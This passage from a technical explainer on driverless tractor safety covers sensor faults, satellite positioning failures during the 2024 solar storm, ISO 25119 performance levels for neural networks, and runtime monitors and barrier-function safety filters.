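- Dust weakens both cameras and lidar. On a hot, dry afternoon, the ground may also be as warm as a person's skin or clothing, so a thermal camera can fail at the same time. Radar is the most useful addition here.
- Mud thrown up by a wheel can cover every sensor on one side of the machine.
- A shared power supply, processor or mounting can disable several working sensors together.
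- Training data can be a shared cause, too. Two neural networks that have seen no images of people lying down may both fail to recognise one.

The rule for combining the sensors also affects how often the tractor stops falsely or misses a person. If the tractor stops when either sensor detects something, it makes every false stop that either sensor would cause. If it stops only when both sensors detect something, most false stops disappear, but in the example it would miss nearly 13% of people. A compromise is to slow down when one sensor detects something and stop when the other confirms it or the object comes closer. One sensor alone must still be able to trigger a stop before the person is within the required distance.

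Detection software may not make good use of an additional sensor. *Comparing Apples and Oranges* points out that the best detectors on a leading urban benchmark ignored the available lidar data. That may be sensible when street images are clear, but in a dark field it would waste the lidar.

Safety engineers treat the combined system as needing its own limits. IEC, the international standards body for electrical technology, deals separately with the limits of use, detection capability and sensing zones after fusion in IEC/TS 62998-1, its specification for sensors that protect people. A draft successor, IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2026), covers both individual sensors and sensor systems. On a tractor with a camera and radar, the capability in thick dust may be little better than that of the radar alone. If the radar detects people reliably only up to 8 m, the tractor in the earlier table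 has to slow to 9.5 km/h on firm soil, regardless of the camera's range on a clear day.

A view from above may help detect a person lying in tall crop more than another sensor on the cab would, because it passes through less vegetation. Some farmers already fly drones with thermal cameras over meadows in the early morning, when the ground is cool, to find fawns before mowing. The same search could find a person, but somebody might still enter the field after the flight, so a harvester that relies on it would also need a way to keep people out or detect them as they enter.

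## Sensor faults and loss of satellite positioning

A working camera can fail to show a person in tall wheat. Sensors can also break, and a satellite receiver can report a position metres from the true one. The controller then acts on wrong data. Software can't directly detect a bent bracket or a torn cable, so it helps to classify faults by their effect on the data the controller receives.

| What the controller receives | Farm example | How hard it is to notice |
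|---|---|---|
| No signal | A branch tears the cable off a wheel speed sensor | Easy, because messages stop arriving |
| Frozen value | A receiver keeps repeating its last position | Easy if the value should be changing, harder if it normally stays almost constant |
| Constant bias | A branch pushes the satellite antenna 5 cm sideways | Very hard, because the value still responds normally |
| Slow drift | A sensor that measures turning rate warms up in the sun | Very hard, because each change is tiny |
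| Noise | A loose plug makes the steering angle jump about | Fairly easy, because the readings scatter more |
| Delay | An overloaded computer passes on positions late | Hard, unless each reading carries the time of measurement |
| Plausible but false value | A signal reflected by a metal silo shifts the position by 1 m | Hardest, because the value looks normal |

A bias like the one from the bent antenna is hard to notice because the display shows an error of zero while the tractor runs 5 cm to one side of every line. When the tractor turns round, the offset points the other way across the field, so the gaps between passes are alternately 10 cm too wide and 10 cm too narrow. The farmer may not notice this until the crop comes up.

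A frozen sensor reading can make the controller steer the tractor away from its line. Suppose the simple steering controller from the section on slopes drives at 2 m/s, and its distance reading freezes at 3 cm to the left. The controller keeps correcting to the right, and after ten seconds the tractor is about 15 cm to the right of its line. Delayed readings can also cause problems. If position and heading both arrive more than about 0.9 seconds late, the same controller makes the tractor weave in ever larger swings. At 10 km/h, the limit is about 0.7 seconds.

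These results follow from the controller's equations, but with a neural network, an engineer usually has to feed in the faulty signal and observe what happens. Even a missing signal can cause trouble, because a network needs a number for every input. If the software fills the gap with a zero, the network receives the same input as when the tractor is exactly on its line.

The steering experiments described earlier suggest that an unfamiliar delay can make a trained network fail. They did not include frozen, biased or drifting sensor readings, so they don't show how a network would perform with those.

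### Detecting a fault

The usual method compares each measurement with a prediction:

1. The software predicts the measurement. For example, it uses wheel speed and turning rate to calculate that the tractor should be 2 cm to the left of its line.
2. It compares the prediction with the reported value. If the receiver reports 37 cm to the left, the difference, which engineers call the residual, is 35 cm.
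3. It divides the residual by its expected spread, the typical difference when nothing is wrong. With a spread of 10 cm, the result is 3.5.
4. It raises an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold, such as 3.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection. The table assumes a spread of 10 cm, ten comparisons a second and independent, normally distributed errors. The last column is for a reported position that drifts sideways at 0.1 m/s.

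| Threshold | Residual needed | False alarms | Time to detect the drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3 m | 97 per hour | 3 s |
| 4 | 0.4 m | 2.3 per hour | 4 s |
| 5 | 0.5 m | One in 48 hours | 5 s |

The highest threshold is the only practical one, but the drift then goes unnoticed for 5 seconds. The controller follows the false position during that time, so the tractor can end up nearly half a metre off its line, while the sample requirement allows only 10 cm. To meet that requirement with the same rate of false alarms, the designer would have to reduce the spread to 2 cm, for instance with better sensors. A requirement for fault detection should therefore limit both how far the tractor may stray before the alarm and how often false alarms may occur.

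The prediction must also be independent of the sensor it checks. If the software started each prediction from the last reported position, the drift would add only 1 cm between two comparisons, and the alarm would never sound.

Engineers can train a network to make the prediction, but the network is then vulnerable to distribution shift. On soil wetter than any in the training data, for example, the wheels slip more and the residual grows even though every sensor works. Engineers can't tell from the residual alone whether a sensor has failed or the soil has changed.

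### Dead reckoning

When satellite signals fail, the tractor can estimate its position from its last known position, its speed and its changes of heading. This method, called dead reckoning, needs no outside signal, but its errors accumulate.

Suppose the sensor that measures turning rate has a constant bias b. After t seconds the estimated heading is wrong by b·t, and at speed v the sideways error has grown to

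½·v·b·t²

If v = 2 m/s and b = 0.1° per second (0.00175 radians per second), the error is about 17 cm after 10 seconds and 1.6 m after 30 seconds. It reaches the sample requirement's 10 cm limit after about 7.6 seconds, or 15 m of driving.

A heading that is already wrong by 0.5° when the signals fail adds another 17 cm of error in the first 10 seconds. Side slip can add even more. The 5-tonne tractor in the earlier example slips by 2.8° on a 10% slope, and the wheel and turning-rate sensors don't measure this slip. If the software ignored it, the estimated sideways position would be off by almost another 10 cm every second. A slip estimate from just before the outage would remove most of this error until the slope or soil changed.

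Dead reckoning can therefore bridge a few seconds behind a row of trees, but not an outage of several minutes.

Dead-reckoning errors also limit the fault check. With the assumed bias, the dead-reckoned position is wrong by 0.5 m after 17 seconds, so a longer comparison would trigger the alarm even if the satellite position were correct. A satellite position that drifts at 2 cm/s moves only 34 cm in 17 seconds, so the drift could go undetected indefinitely. The tractor can reduce the dead-reckoning error by measuring the sensor's bias while standing still, when the true turning rate is zero. If that reduced the bias to 0.01° per second, the comparison could run for 53 seconds, and the drift would trigger the alarm after about 25 seconds.

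### How satellite positions go wrong

RTK positioning can fail when the tractor loses the corrections from its reference station, for example in a hollow with no mobile reception. The receiver can keep using the last corrections for a short time, but its error then grows from centimetres towards metres. Receivers normally report this change, so the controller can respond if it is designed to receive this information. The return of the corrections can also be dangerous because the reported position may suddenly jump. If it jumps by 1 m, the example controller commands a steering angle of 23°. Limiting how fast the steering can move would make the swerve less abrupt.

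Reflected satellite signals are harder to notice. A signal that bounces off a silo or metal shed travels further than a direct one, so the receiver overestimates its distance from the satellite. Sheds and trees often stand at the edge of a field, where a wrong position is most likely to take the machine across the boundary.

Other radio transmitters can also jam or spoof satellite signals. Jamming overpowers the weak signals, which usually leaves the receiver without a position. Spoofing imitates them, so the receiver may calculate a false position and report it as accurate. A spoofer that starts with the tractor's true position and shifts it slowly produces the same kind of drift that is hard to detect with the residual check.

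Disturbances in the ionosphere, the electrically charged upper layer of the atmosphere, affect satellite positioning across whole regions at once. They delay the satellite signals and make them flicker in strength and phase. RTK receivers reach centimetre accuracy by tracking the cycles of the radio wave, and flicker can make them lose count. Corrections from the reference station also work less well, because the station and the tractor may receive signals through differently disturbed parts of the ionosphere.

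### The solar storm of May 2024

The solar storm of 10–12 May 2024, known as the Gannon storm, showed how loss of satellite positioning can disrupt farm work. It struck the American Midwest in the middle of maize planting. The storm reached G5, the top of the American scale for such storms, for the first time since October 2003, according to *GIC-Related Observations During the May 2024 Geomagnetic Storm in the United States* (2025).

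*Spatio-Temporal Evolution of Mid-Latitude GPS Scintillation and Position Errors* (Younas, 2025) reports position errors of up to 70 m in the central United States. The study used fixed receivers with known positions, so the errors can't have come from machine movement. Live Science's *May 2024 solar storm cost $500 million in damages to farmers* (2025) reports that the worst disruption lasted about six hours and that conditions were unsettled for up to two days.

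The 70 m figure applies to precise point positioning, which uses corrections for the satellites instead of a nearby reference station. Tractors with RTK may have had smaller errors. However, Younas also found that a method similar to RTK, which calculates positions afterwards using a reference station, became unstable when the storm arrived and remained unstable until the recovery phase. GPS World reports that systems relying on a network of stations probably had errors for even longer because the disturbances were local.

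Farmers' reports fit these measurements. In FOX Weather's *Extreme solar storms took tractors in circles while farmers were planting crops*, forecaster Dahl relays accounts from North Dakota of tractors that were 10 feet (3 m) off and drove in circles. Others described jolting, freezing and steering problems, according to *How the sun threatens your nuts*. MPR News' *Gannon solar storm cost corn growers a billion dollars* (2026) reports that many farmers first suspected a mechanical fault and learned the cause only by talking to friends. The drivers of these tractors could see that something was wrong and stop, but a driverless tractor would have needed to detect the error itself.

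The disruption is well documented, but its cost is much less certain. In *Impact of the Gannon Storm on corn*, Griffin describes the widely quoted $500 million figure as an initial estimate. His later calculations, in *SpaceWx Economics*, range from $70 million to $1.7 billion for maize in 12 states.

The calculation for Illinois shows why the range is so wide. Griffin assumes a four-hour outage, which stops a 40-foot planter from sowing about 85 acres (34 hectares). Planting that area three weeks late reduces the yield by 49 bushels per acre, a loss of about $16,500 for the farm at $4 a bushel. With a one-week delay, the loss is about $2,750. The highest total also assumes that three-quarters of the farms with satellite guidance used vulnerable corrections. MPR News gives an average loss of $17,000 per affected farm, which is close to the three-week result and was probably also calculated.

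Later storms also disrupted satellite positioning. Griffin, Thompson and Porter discuss one that struck about three weeks afterwards, when farmers in Georgia still had several hundred thousand acres of cotton and peanuts to plant. A storm on 11 November 2025 caused errors of up to 10 m and affected the United States from coast to coast for hours. TechRadar's *Researchers report on a solar storm that caused a GPS glitch* says it reached the maximum level, but an article reposted in RNT Foundation's *November 2025 geomagnetic superstorm 30 ft GPS errors (farming impacts)* rates it G4, one level lower. The researchers gave no details of any incidents with farm machines, and the storm came outside the main farming season. In June 2026, experts told MPR News that there had been no widespread upgrades since the Gannon storm.

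### Position integrity

A receiver that is usually accurate to 2 cm can still be wrong by 3 m, so a driverless machine needs a reliable limit on the error in each position. Integrity is the receiver's ability to provide this limit, or to warn when it can't. The true error should exceed the limit, called the protection level, only with a stated, very small probability.

The protection level is much larger than the typical error. Suppose the typical error is 2 cm and the allowed probability of the error exceeding the limit is one in ten million. If the errors are normally distributed, the limit is 5.3 times the typical error, or about 11 cm. The receiver must also allow for faults too small for it to detect. If these could add 10 cm, the protection level would be about 21 cm. These values are assumptions, but they show why advertised centimetre accuracy is not enough to establish safety.

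The machine's designer sets an alert limit, the largest position error the task can tolerate. If the protection level exceeds this limit, the controller must stop relying on the position, even if the position is correct.

A receiver detects a bad signal by checking whether its measured distances to the satellites agree. It needs four satellites to calculate a position. A fifth can reveal that a distance is wrong, and a sixth can help identify which one. The check works best when only one or two satellites are affected. However, Younas found that signals from all satellites were disturbed at the same time during extreme auroras, which led to sudden errors of up to about 10 m. The protection level, which is the receiver's estimated limit on its position error, could then be too small if it is calculated by assuming that most signals are good.

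The receiver manufacturer u-blox says in *Autonomous agriculture safety* that its safety-related satellite products comply with ISO 25119 up to AgPL d, the second-highest of the standard's five grades for dependable safety functions. It also says they address integrity, but gives no protection level. A receiver's grade is useful evidence about faults in its electronics and software, but a tractor designer can't use it to determine how large the position error could become beside a metal shed or during a solar storm.

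### Staying inside the operating zone

ISO 18497-3 covers machines that use perception, supervisory or other systems to prevent "unintended excursions" beyond the boundary of their autonomous operating zone. The 2022 draft requires the design to prevent the machine from failing to detect the boundary, detecting it too late, misclassifying it, or getting its location or orientation wrong. These errors correspond to the obstacle errors in Part 2. The published 2024 edition keeps the draft's headings for boundary detection, operational limits, monitoring, and faults and failures.

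The standard doesn't cover the zone itself, so the rules for where to draw the boundary must come from elsewhere. The European edition also lists stopping, uncontrolled movements and failure of the control circuit among the legal requirements that Part 3 does not cover. A manufacturer can therefore follow Part 3 and still need other standards to show that the machine will stop at the edge of the field.

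A manufacturer can make a duty to prevent location errors testable by stating it as a distance. A tractor that drives straight at the boundary at 2 m/s, reacts after 0.5 seconds and brakes at 2 m/s² needs 2 m to stop. With a protection level of 21 cm, the software has to begin the stop when the tractor's foremost point is still about 2.2 m from the boundary. If the corrections fail and the protection level rises to 3 m, this distance increases to 5 m, and a tractor already closer than that should stop at once.

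The same calculation must include errors in the boundary map. If someone recorded the edge of a ditch 1 m too far out, even a perfect receiver would guide the tractor into it.

### Does redundancy solve the problem?

A common way to handle sensor faults is to fit a second or third sensor for the same job. This redundancy works well against independent faults. If one of two wheel speed sensors loses its cable, the controller can use the other, and if one of two satellite receivers freezes, the controller can soon detect the fault because their reported positions differ.

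A second satellite receiver greatly reduces the calculated chance of losing positioning if the two receivers fail independently. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in any hour, the chance of both failing in the same hour is 1 in 100 million. But if 5% of failures have a common cause that disables both, the chance is about 1 in 200,000, which is 500 times higher. A third receiver of the same kind barely changes this if the common cause affects it too.

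Two receivers on one cab roof share many possible causes of failure. They may use the same power supply, correction service and software, and a jammer near the field affects both. Receivers that also use European or Chinese satellites are better protected against a fault in the American system, but a disturbance in the ionosphere can affect signals from all three systems.

Agreement between sensors can be misleading. During a solar storm, two satellite receivers side by side may report almost the same wrong position, so comparing them does not reveal the error. If both place the tractor 40 cm left of its line while dead reckoning correctly places it 5 cm left, a majority vote would reject the correct position.

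A sensor that works on a different physical principle gives better protection. Griffin says in *Powerful solar storms are a nightmare for farmers* that developers of the next generation of autonomous machines are working on machine vision to avoid being vulnerable to GPS outages. A camera that follows crop rows doesn't depend on the ionosphere, and its sideways error doesn't keep growing as it does with dead reckoning. However, the camera needs visible rows, and a planter on bare soil may have none. Live Science quotes Griffin as saying that planters no longer have the physical markers that once guided the next pass. Dust can also block the camera's view, and a tractor that relied on it for both steering and detecting people would then lose both.

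For each pair of redundant sensors, a robustness requirement should name the shared causes of failure the machine must withstand, and for how long. For satellite positioning, the requirement should cover a complete outage of several hours. During the geomagnetic storm of May 2024, a driverless tractor with no other way to find its line would have had to stop and wait.

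## Safety performance levels and learned software

Engineers can use ISO 25119 to determine how dependable each function of a farm machine's control system has to be. They rate each hazard and convert the ratings into a required agricultural performance level (AgPL), from a (least demanding) to e (most demanding).

Part 1 of the standard, ISO's *Tractors and machinery for agriculture and forestry* (2018), contains the general principles and definitions. It remains current after ISO confirmed it in 2024, but by mid-2026 a committee was reviewing a draft of the next edition. Part 2 contains the rating method, and its third edition (2019) revised only one annex. DIN, the German standards body, lists a European revision of Part 2 that began in October 2025. The ratings below follow ISO's 2017 draft of Part 2 because ISO charges for the final text.

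### Rating a hazard

A team from several departments, such as electronics, testing and service, considers what a malfunction could do in a particular working situation. The team rates how badly the malfunction could injure someone (severity, S), how often or for how long people are in danger (exposure, E), and whether they could still avoid the harm (controllability, C).

| Class | Severity | Exposure by frequency | Exposure by share of operating time | Controllability |
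|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | First aid at most | Once in a lifetime | Below 0.01% | Easy to avoid harm |
| 1 | Injury with full recovery | Less than once a year | 0.01–0.1% | More than 99% of people avoid harm |
| 2 | Severe injury, survival probable | More than once a year | 0.1–1% | More than 90% of people avoid harm |
| 3 | Life-threatening injury, survival uncertain | More than once a month | 1–10% | People generally can't avoid harm |
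| 4 | – | Almost every operation | Above 10% | – |

A chart then gives the level for each combination of ratings. Some combinations lead to "QM", meaning ordinary quality management is enough. If a function has several hazards, the highest of their levels applies. A standard for a particular type of machine can set the level in advance; otherwise, the manufacturer has to determine it.

The team must ignore the design of the safety electronics while it rates the hazard. Otherwise a manufacturer could cite good hardware to justify a low requirement, then use that requirement to justify cheaper hardware.

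### What a level demands

The level that a function reaches depends on four things:

- Hardware category, which describes how the parts are arranged. In the simplest category, a single fault can disable the function. Categories 3 and 4 add a second channel (a chain of sensor, computer and actuator), and engineers also have to consider causes that could disable both channels.
- Mean time to dangerous failure, the average time before a channel fails in a way that could create a hazard.
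- Diagnostic coverage, the share of dangerous failures that the system detects by itself.
- Software requirement level (B, 1, 2 or 3), which determines how strictly engineers must specify, write and test the software.

If a steering channel has a mean time to dangerous failure of 20 years and a diagnostic coverage of 90%, a fleet of 1,000 tractors would have about 50 dangerous failures in a year of use, five of them undetected. Raising the coverage to 99% would reduce the undetected failures to one every two years. Designers can trade these properties against each other within limits. For instance, one very reliable channel can reach the same performance level as two less reliable ones.

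The hardware figures describe random failures, such as a cracked solder joint. A gap in a network's training causes what ISO calls a systematic failure, which has a fixed cause that only a change to the design or another part of the process can remove. A computer with a mean time to dangerous failure of 100 years can run a network that has missed people in straw-coloured clothes from the start, and a second computer running the same network would miss them too. Engineers could also call such a miss a functional insufficiency, which would put it outside the scope of ISO 25119, because the standard covers only malfunctions. The draft of the next edition keeps this limit, and its scope does not mention machine learning.

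### Example: unintended steering towards a bystander

A tractor with a wheelbase of 2.42 m drives at 10 km/h past a worker who stands 3 m to one side and a few metres ahead. A fault suddenly turns the front wheels 10° towards the worker. After about 7.1 m, or 2.6 seconds, the front of the tractor has moved 3 m sideways and hits the worker.

If a driver is on board and brakes at 2 m/s², the tractor needs 1.9 m to stop once braking begins. The driver therefore has almost 1.9 seconds to react. Most drivers would probably react in time, though not one who is looking back at the implement. The rating is C2 if more than 90% of drivers would react in time.

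If there is no driver, the supervisor would have to notice an alert on a tablet, understand it and send a stop command within the same 1.9 seconds, which is hardly realistic. The worker could step aside, but he may have his back turned and be used to the noise. The rating is C3 unless the manufacturer can show that more than 90% of people would escape.

In the first edition of ISO's Part 2 (2010), controllability depended on what a "properly trained operator" could do, and the 2017 draft refers to a typical operator, "trained if practicable". Both assume that an operator is present to react. Happich and colleagues list how to describe functional safety without an operator among the industry's main open questions.

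The severity is S3 in both cases because the tractor could run the worker over. The exposure is harder to rate. If someone stands this close for three minutes of each ten-hour day, the exposure is E2 by duration (0.5% of the operating time) but E4 by frequency, because it happens on almost every job. Engineers had to use the higher rating under the first edition, whereas under the draft they are to use the more appropriate one.

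With an exposure rating of E4, the driverless tractor has the highest rating on all three scales, so its steering needs AgPL e. With a driver, the lower controllability rating would normally lead to a lower level. Rating exposure by duration instead would also lower the required level, and can do so by as much as having a driver would.

Removing the driver can make other hazards less severe. If a driverless tractor overturns in an empty field, it damages only property, which counts as S0.

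A manufacturer can reduce the steering hazard by limiting the tractor to 5 km/h, which would give the worker 5.1 seconds to move instead of 2.6, or by adding a fence, which would lower the exposure. But it cannot cite the tractor's person detector to improve the controllability rating, because that rating must assume no additional safety precautions.

Person detection on a driverless tractor can lead to similar ratings, since failing to detect someone can be just as deadly. By comparison, the stated aim of *Designing a perception system for safe autonomous operations in agriculture* (2019) was a system that reaches at least the lowest performance level.

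### Can a neural network reach a high level?

Many safety engineers doubt that a neural network can perform a function with a high required level. Their argument has four premises:

1. Engineers need a complete specification of what the software must do.
2. They must be able to trace each requirement to the part of the software that fulfils it.
3. Their tests must cover the code in a meaningful way.
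4. No other evidence can replace these three things.

Some functions can be specified completely. "Never turn the front wheels by more than 5° at 10 km/h" is one example, and it is easy to check. "Stop for every person" can't be fully specified, because nobody can write down which combinations of pixels show a person. The German research institute fortiss attributes most of the new problems with such systems to the open environment in which they work. This difficulty comes from the task, so a hand-written person detector would have it too.

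A neural network's decisions are inherently hard to trace. Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, notes that people can usually inspect all the code in standard software. If a tractor stops too late, an engineer can find the line that sets the braking distance and correct it. In a network, each decision depends on thousands of numerical settings that also affect many other decisions. Retraining the network to recognise people lying down can therefore change how it reacts to people standing up.

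Code coverage measures how much of a program the tests have run. If a hand-written program brakes harder above 12 km/h, a test at 8 km/h doesn't run the instruction for harder braking, and the coverage figure is lower as a result. A neural network's program mostly repeats the same multiplications and additions for every image, so a single test image can bring coverage close to 100%. That figure is almost no evidence of how the network will handle the next image.

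The first three premises are therefore largely true of a network that detects people. The conclusion then depends on the fourth premise, to which there are three replies.

### Specifying the data and the range

Engineers can specify the training data and the range of conditions instead of the network's inner workings. For example, they could require 2,000 images of people lying in wheat, taken in at least 50 fields, and a separate test set with its own pass mark. They could then trace the requirement to the data and test results. The framework by Felske and colleagues would provide the list of conditions.

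Data requirements work as long as engineers can list the relevant conditions and collect data for them. Ten conditions with four variants each produce more than a million combinations, so the data will cover only some of them. Engineers may also overlook a condition, such as the colour of a worker's clothes. Even a network trained on complete data may have learned the wrong thing from it. Data requirements are probably necessary at every performance level, but they are not sufficient for the high ones.

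### Bounding the function's task

The second approach is to limit what the network can do. For example, hand-written software can control whether a clutch may close and at what pressure, while a network only optimizes how smoothly the clutch fills.

The same idea works for steering. Suppose the simple steering controller from the section on slopes sets the steering angle and a network may adjust it by at most 1°. A constant correction of 1° moves the tractor 4.4 cm off its line. If the network switched between +1° and −1° at the worst possible moments, the deviation would reach about 5.2 cm. This 5.2 cm bound holds for any network, however badly trained, at any constant speed, provided that the model is accurate and the steering has no delay. Engineers then only need to show that the few lines of code that enforce the 1° limit are dependable enough.

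Bounding works when a simple rule can separate safe commands from dangerous ones. It doesn't work for person detection, because no simple rule can detect when the network has missed someone. For such functions, the designer can reduce the machine's speed or add a separate safety channel.

Schöning and Pfisterer (2023), in *Safe and Trustful AI for Closed-Loop Control Systems*, take a similar position. They argue that people distrust learned controllers because these have too many settings for complete testing. Their advice depends on what the AI does:

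- If it chooses a conventional controller's settings before the machine goes into use, engineers can carry out the usual safety assessment.
- If it changes these settings during work, the range of possible behaviour becomes too large to test. Schöning and Pfisterer currently advise against this in safety-critical processes. Kayacan and colleagues' fuzzy neural network also kept adjusting itself, although it supplied part of the steering command directly.
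- If it replaces the controller, it needs either a conventional controller to fall back on or a fixed limit on how far it can change the command.

The paper presents designs but no experiments, and it discusses safety in terms of ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. Its most useful suggestion for steering may be to use much smaller networks. Testing 100 values of each input to a six-input network gives a trillion combinations, which a computer could finish in 12 days at a million tests per second. Schöning and Pfisterer warn that even systematic tests can overlook anomalies, so engineers would also need to prove that the output can't jump between neighbouring test points. This method won't work for camera images, because even a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has about 10³⁰ versions.

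### Relying on statistical evidence

The third reply is to treat the network as a closed box and measure how often it fails. Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, criticise the EU's draft AI Act for inadequate procedures for assessing accuracy and robustness. One of the three works for TÜV Austria, a testing company whose business would suit a call for more testing, but they are right that a test supports a claim about real use only if the test cases are a random sample of real use and played no part in the training.

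Learned software needs more evidence to meet a higher safety performance level. ISO 13849, the general standard for machine controls, sets its own level d at less than one dangerous failure per million hours. By that yardstick, if a driverless tractor has to stop for someone once every 100 hours, it must miss fewer than one person in 10,000. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 independent encounters without a miss, and level e would take ten times as many.

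Statistical evidence is therefore practical for judging work quality, since about 300 passes without a failure support a 99% success rate in a given condition. It may also be enough for safety functions with a low required performance level. High levels require a very large number of test encounters, and engineers may have to repeat the tests whenever they retrain the network.

The argument against neural networks is strong for a network that must detect people at performance level d or e, but weak for a small network whose commands stay within safe limits. A manufacturer could also combine the replies to this argument in an assurance case, a structured argument that links each safety claim to its evidence. KAN, a German commission on occupational safety and standardisation, has recommended more research on assurance cases for AI.

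### Standards for AI in safety functions

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report with the number TR 5469, deals directly with functional safety and AI. It describes risk factors and methods for three uses of AI, each of which could occur on a tractor:

- AI performs the safety function, as when a network detects a person and triggers a stop.
- A conventional safety function guards a machine that AI controls, like the limit on the steering correction.
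- AI helps engineers to design a safety function, for example by choosing a controller's settings.

The ISO/IEC report applies to any industry, so a tractor manufacturer can use it. As a technical report, it provides information but sets no requirements. The British standards catalogue still listed it as current in August 2026.

Its planned successor, TS 22440, is a technical specification in three parts. ISO/IEC registered Part 1, which will contain the requirements, in May 2024. Part 2 gives guidance on the same three uses, with specific details on machine learning. ISO/IEC intends it for all types of AI unless it states otherwise. Part 3 gives examples, and the comment period for its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026. A committee draft is an early stage, so manufacturers probably still have no final version in late 2026.

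ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers safety and AI in road vehicles, but not tractors working in a field. An annex to Part 2 of ISO 25119 explains how to use components designed to ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, so a tractor manufacturer could reuse a car's camera computer. But the annex dates from 2019, five years before ISO/PAS 8800, and a network trained on street images might still fail in a field.

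None of these documents shows how to assign an AgPL to a neural network. A manufacturer can use the general ones as guidance, but must itself work out how they connect to ISO 25119. For the first step, agrifoodTEF's *Assessment of Hazard and Risk for Autonomous Agricultural Robots* offers developers an expert-reviewed hazard rating under ISO 25119, ISO 13849 or an earlier version of ISO 21448.

### Missing incident data

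The rating method also needs data that hardly exist for driverless machines. John Shutske, a farm safety specialist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told California's workplace safety board in *Evidence of Safety in Autonomous and Highly-Automated Agricultural Machines* that traditional methods require estimates of the probability of incidents, and that the data for these are lacking. Risk assessors often rely on records of past injuries and deaths, but a new type of machine has none. American injury statistics have only recently begun to identify incidents with farm robots and autonomous machines.

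In the steering example, the missing data affect two of the three ratings. If people stand near the tractor for 1.5% of its operating time instead of 0.5%, the exposure rating rises from E2 to E3. The controllability rating depends on how many people would step aside in time, which nobody has measured. A manufacturer could do so in a safe experiment, perhaps with a simulator. If 29 randomly chosen people all avoided the tractor, that would support an avoidance rate above 90% with 95% confidence. The result would apply only to people like the participants, and adults who expect a test may react faster than someone at the end of a long shift.

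Shutske considers hours of operation without an injury only a start, because they don't show which situations the machine encountered. Ten thousand hours in empty fields are weak evidence of how it reacts to people. He wants manufacturers to record encounters, close calls and successful stops, together with the conditions at the time. He also suggests pooling anonymous data by task and type of sensor, such as all tractors that use lidar during tillage. This would give small companies more evidence than they could collect alone. However, a record of encounters would leave out people whom the sensors never detected, so someone would have to search the recordings independently for misses.

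Until such data exist, Shutske recommends that engineers, dealers, service staff and operators use structured methods such as fault trees to work out together what could go wrong. He also quotes Hernan Hernandez of the California Farmworker Foundation, who wants farm workers to take part because they know the fields. They may also know how often people stand next to a moving tractor, which would help with the exposure rating.

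## Monitors and fallback controllers

If engineers can't show that a neural network is dependable enough for a safety function, they can use it for ordinary control and add a simpler channel that limits it. The simpler channel must then reach the required AgPL. The 1° limit on steering corrections in the previous section is a basic example. More capable monitors also use the machine's position and speed, so they can restrict the network less in the middle of a field than beside a ditch.

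### One control cycle

A common design is the Simplex architecture. According to *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), it has a high-performance controller, a more reliable fallback controller and a decision module that switches between them. Suppose a tractor has to stay within 1 m of its line and is already 60 cm off it. One cycle might run as follows:

1. The network proposes a steering angle.
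2. The decision module predicts that this angle would put the tractor 75 cm off its line after 0.75 seconds. The fallback controller would then need another 30 cm to turn the tractor back, so the error would reach 1.05 m.
3. This exceeds 1 m, so the module rejects the command and the fallback controller steers. If the prediction had been 95 cm, the module would have passed on the network's command unchanged.
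4. The module returns control to the network once the tractor is within, say, 20 cm of its line. If it did so at 59 cm, the two controllers might alternate several times a second.

The module has to look far enough ahead. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, using a small outdoor robot with a 1 m limit. They injected faults, such as reversed steering commands in the simulations, and measured how far the robot strayed.

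| Look-ahead time | Simulation with the same equations as the proof | Simulation with wheel slip, circular path | Real robot, circular paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 0.98 m | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | – | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 s | – | 0.81 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | – | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

With the shortest look-ahead, the monitor kept every simulated run inside the limit as long as the simulation matched the proof. On the real robot, the same setting allowed an error of more than 11 m, because the proof's equations left out much of the robot's real behaviour. Even the simulation with wheel slip underestimated the look-ahead needed, putting it at half a second. A longer look-ahead makes the fallback controller intervene earlier, so the network is in control less of the time.

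The check took at most 4.13 milliseconds because Jäger and colleagues had done the difficult calculations beforehand. Those calculations took about 100 minutes for each version of the fallback controller.

Engineers can also blend the two controllers' commands instead of switching between them, which makes the steering smoother. But if the network steers 5° left around a tree and the fallback controller steers 5° right, averaging the commands sends the vehicle straight into the tree.

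### Barrier functions

A safety filter changes the proposed command as little as necessary. Many filters use a control barrier function, which measures how far the machine is from a limit, and restrict how quickly that distance may shrink.

Let d be the tractor's distance to the field edge. The filter requires

dd/dt ≥ −α·d

If the tractor drives straight at the edge at speed v, the distance shrinks at that speed, so the rule becomes

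v ≤ α·d

With α = 0.5 per second and the tractor d = 4 m from the edge, the limit on its approach speed is 2 m/s. The filter would cut a proposed 3 m/s to 2 m/s but leave 1.5 m/s unchanged. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) explains that such a rule allows a fast approach far from the boundary and none at the boundary. After two seconds, the tractor would still be at least about 1.5 m from the edge.

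The brakes must be able to slow the tractor as quickly as the rule requires. A tractor at the speed limit has to decelerate at α·v, which at 2 m/s is 1 m/s², the maximum assumed for wet soil in the earlier table. At 10 km/h the tractor would need 1.4 m/s², so the designer would have to reduce α to 0.36, and the tractor would start slowing 7.7 m from the edge instead of 5.6 m.

The guarantee also depends on the distance estimate and its stated error. If the estimate may be wrong by 1 m, the filter has to assume that the tractor is only 3 m from the edge, and the limit falls to 1.5 m/s. Without this allowance, the tractor could end up as much as 1 m beyond the edge even though the filter worked as designed. If the satellite corrections fail and the possible error rises to 3 m, the limit falls to 0.5 m/s.

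Most safety filters assume the machine's position and motion are known exactly, according to Rober, Jia and How's *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026). When the position estimate of their four-legged robot drifted, a standard filter let the robot hit an obstacle. A filter with a learned safety margin avoided the collision, but it has no formal guarantee.

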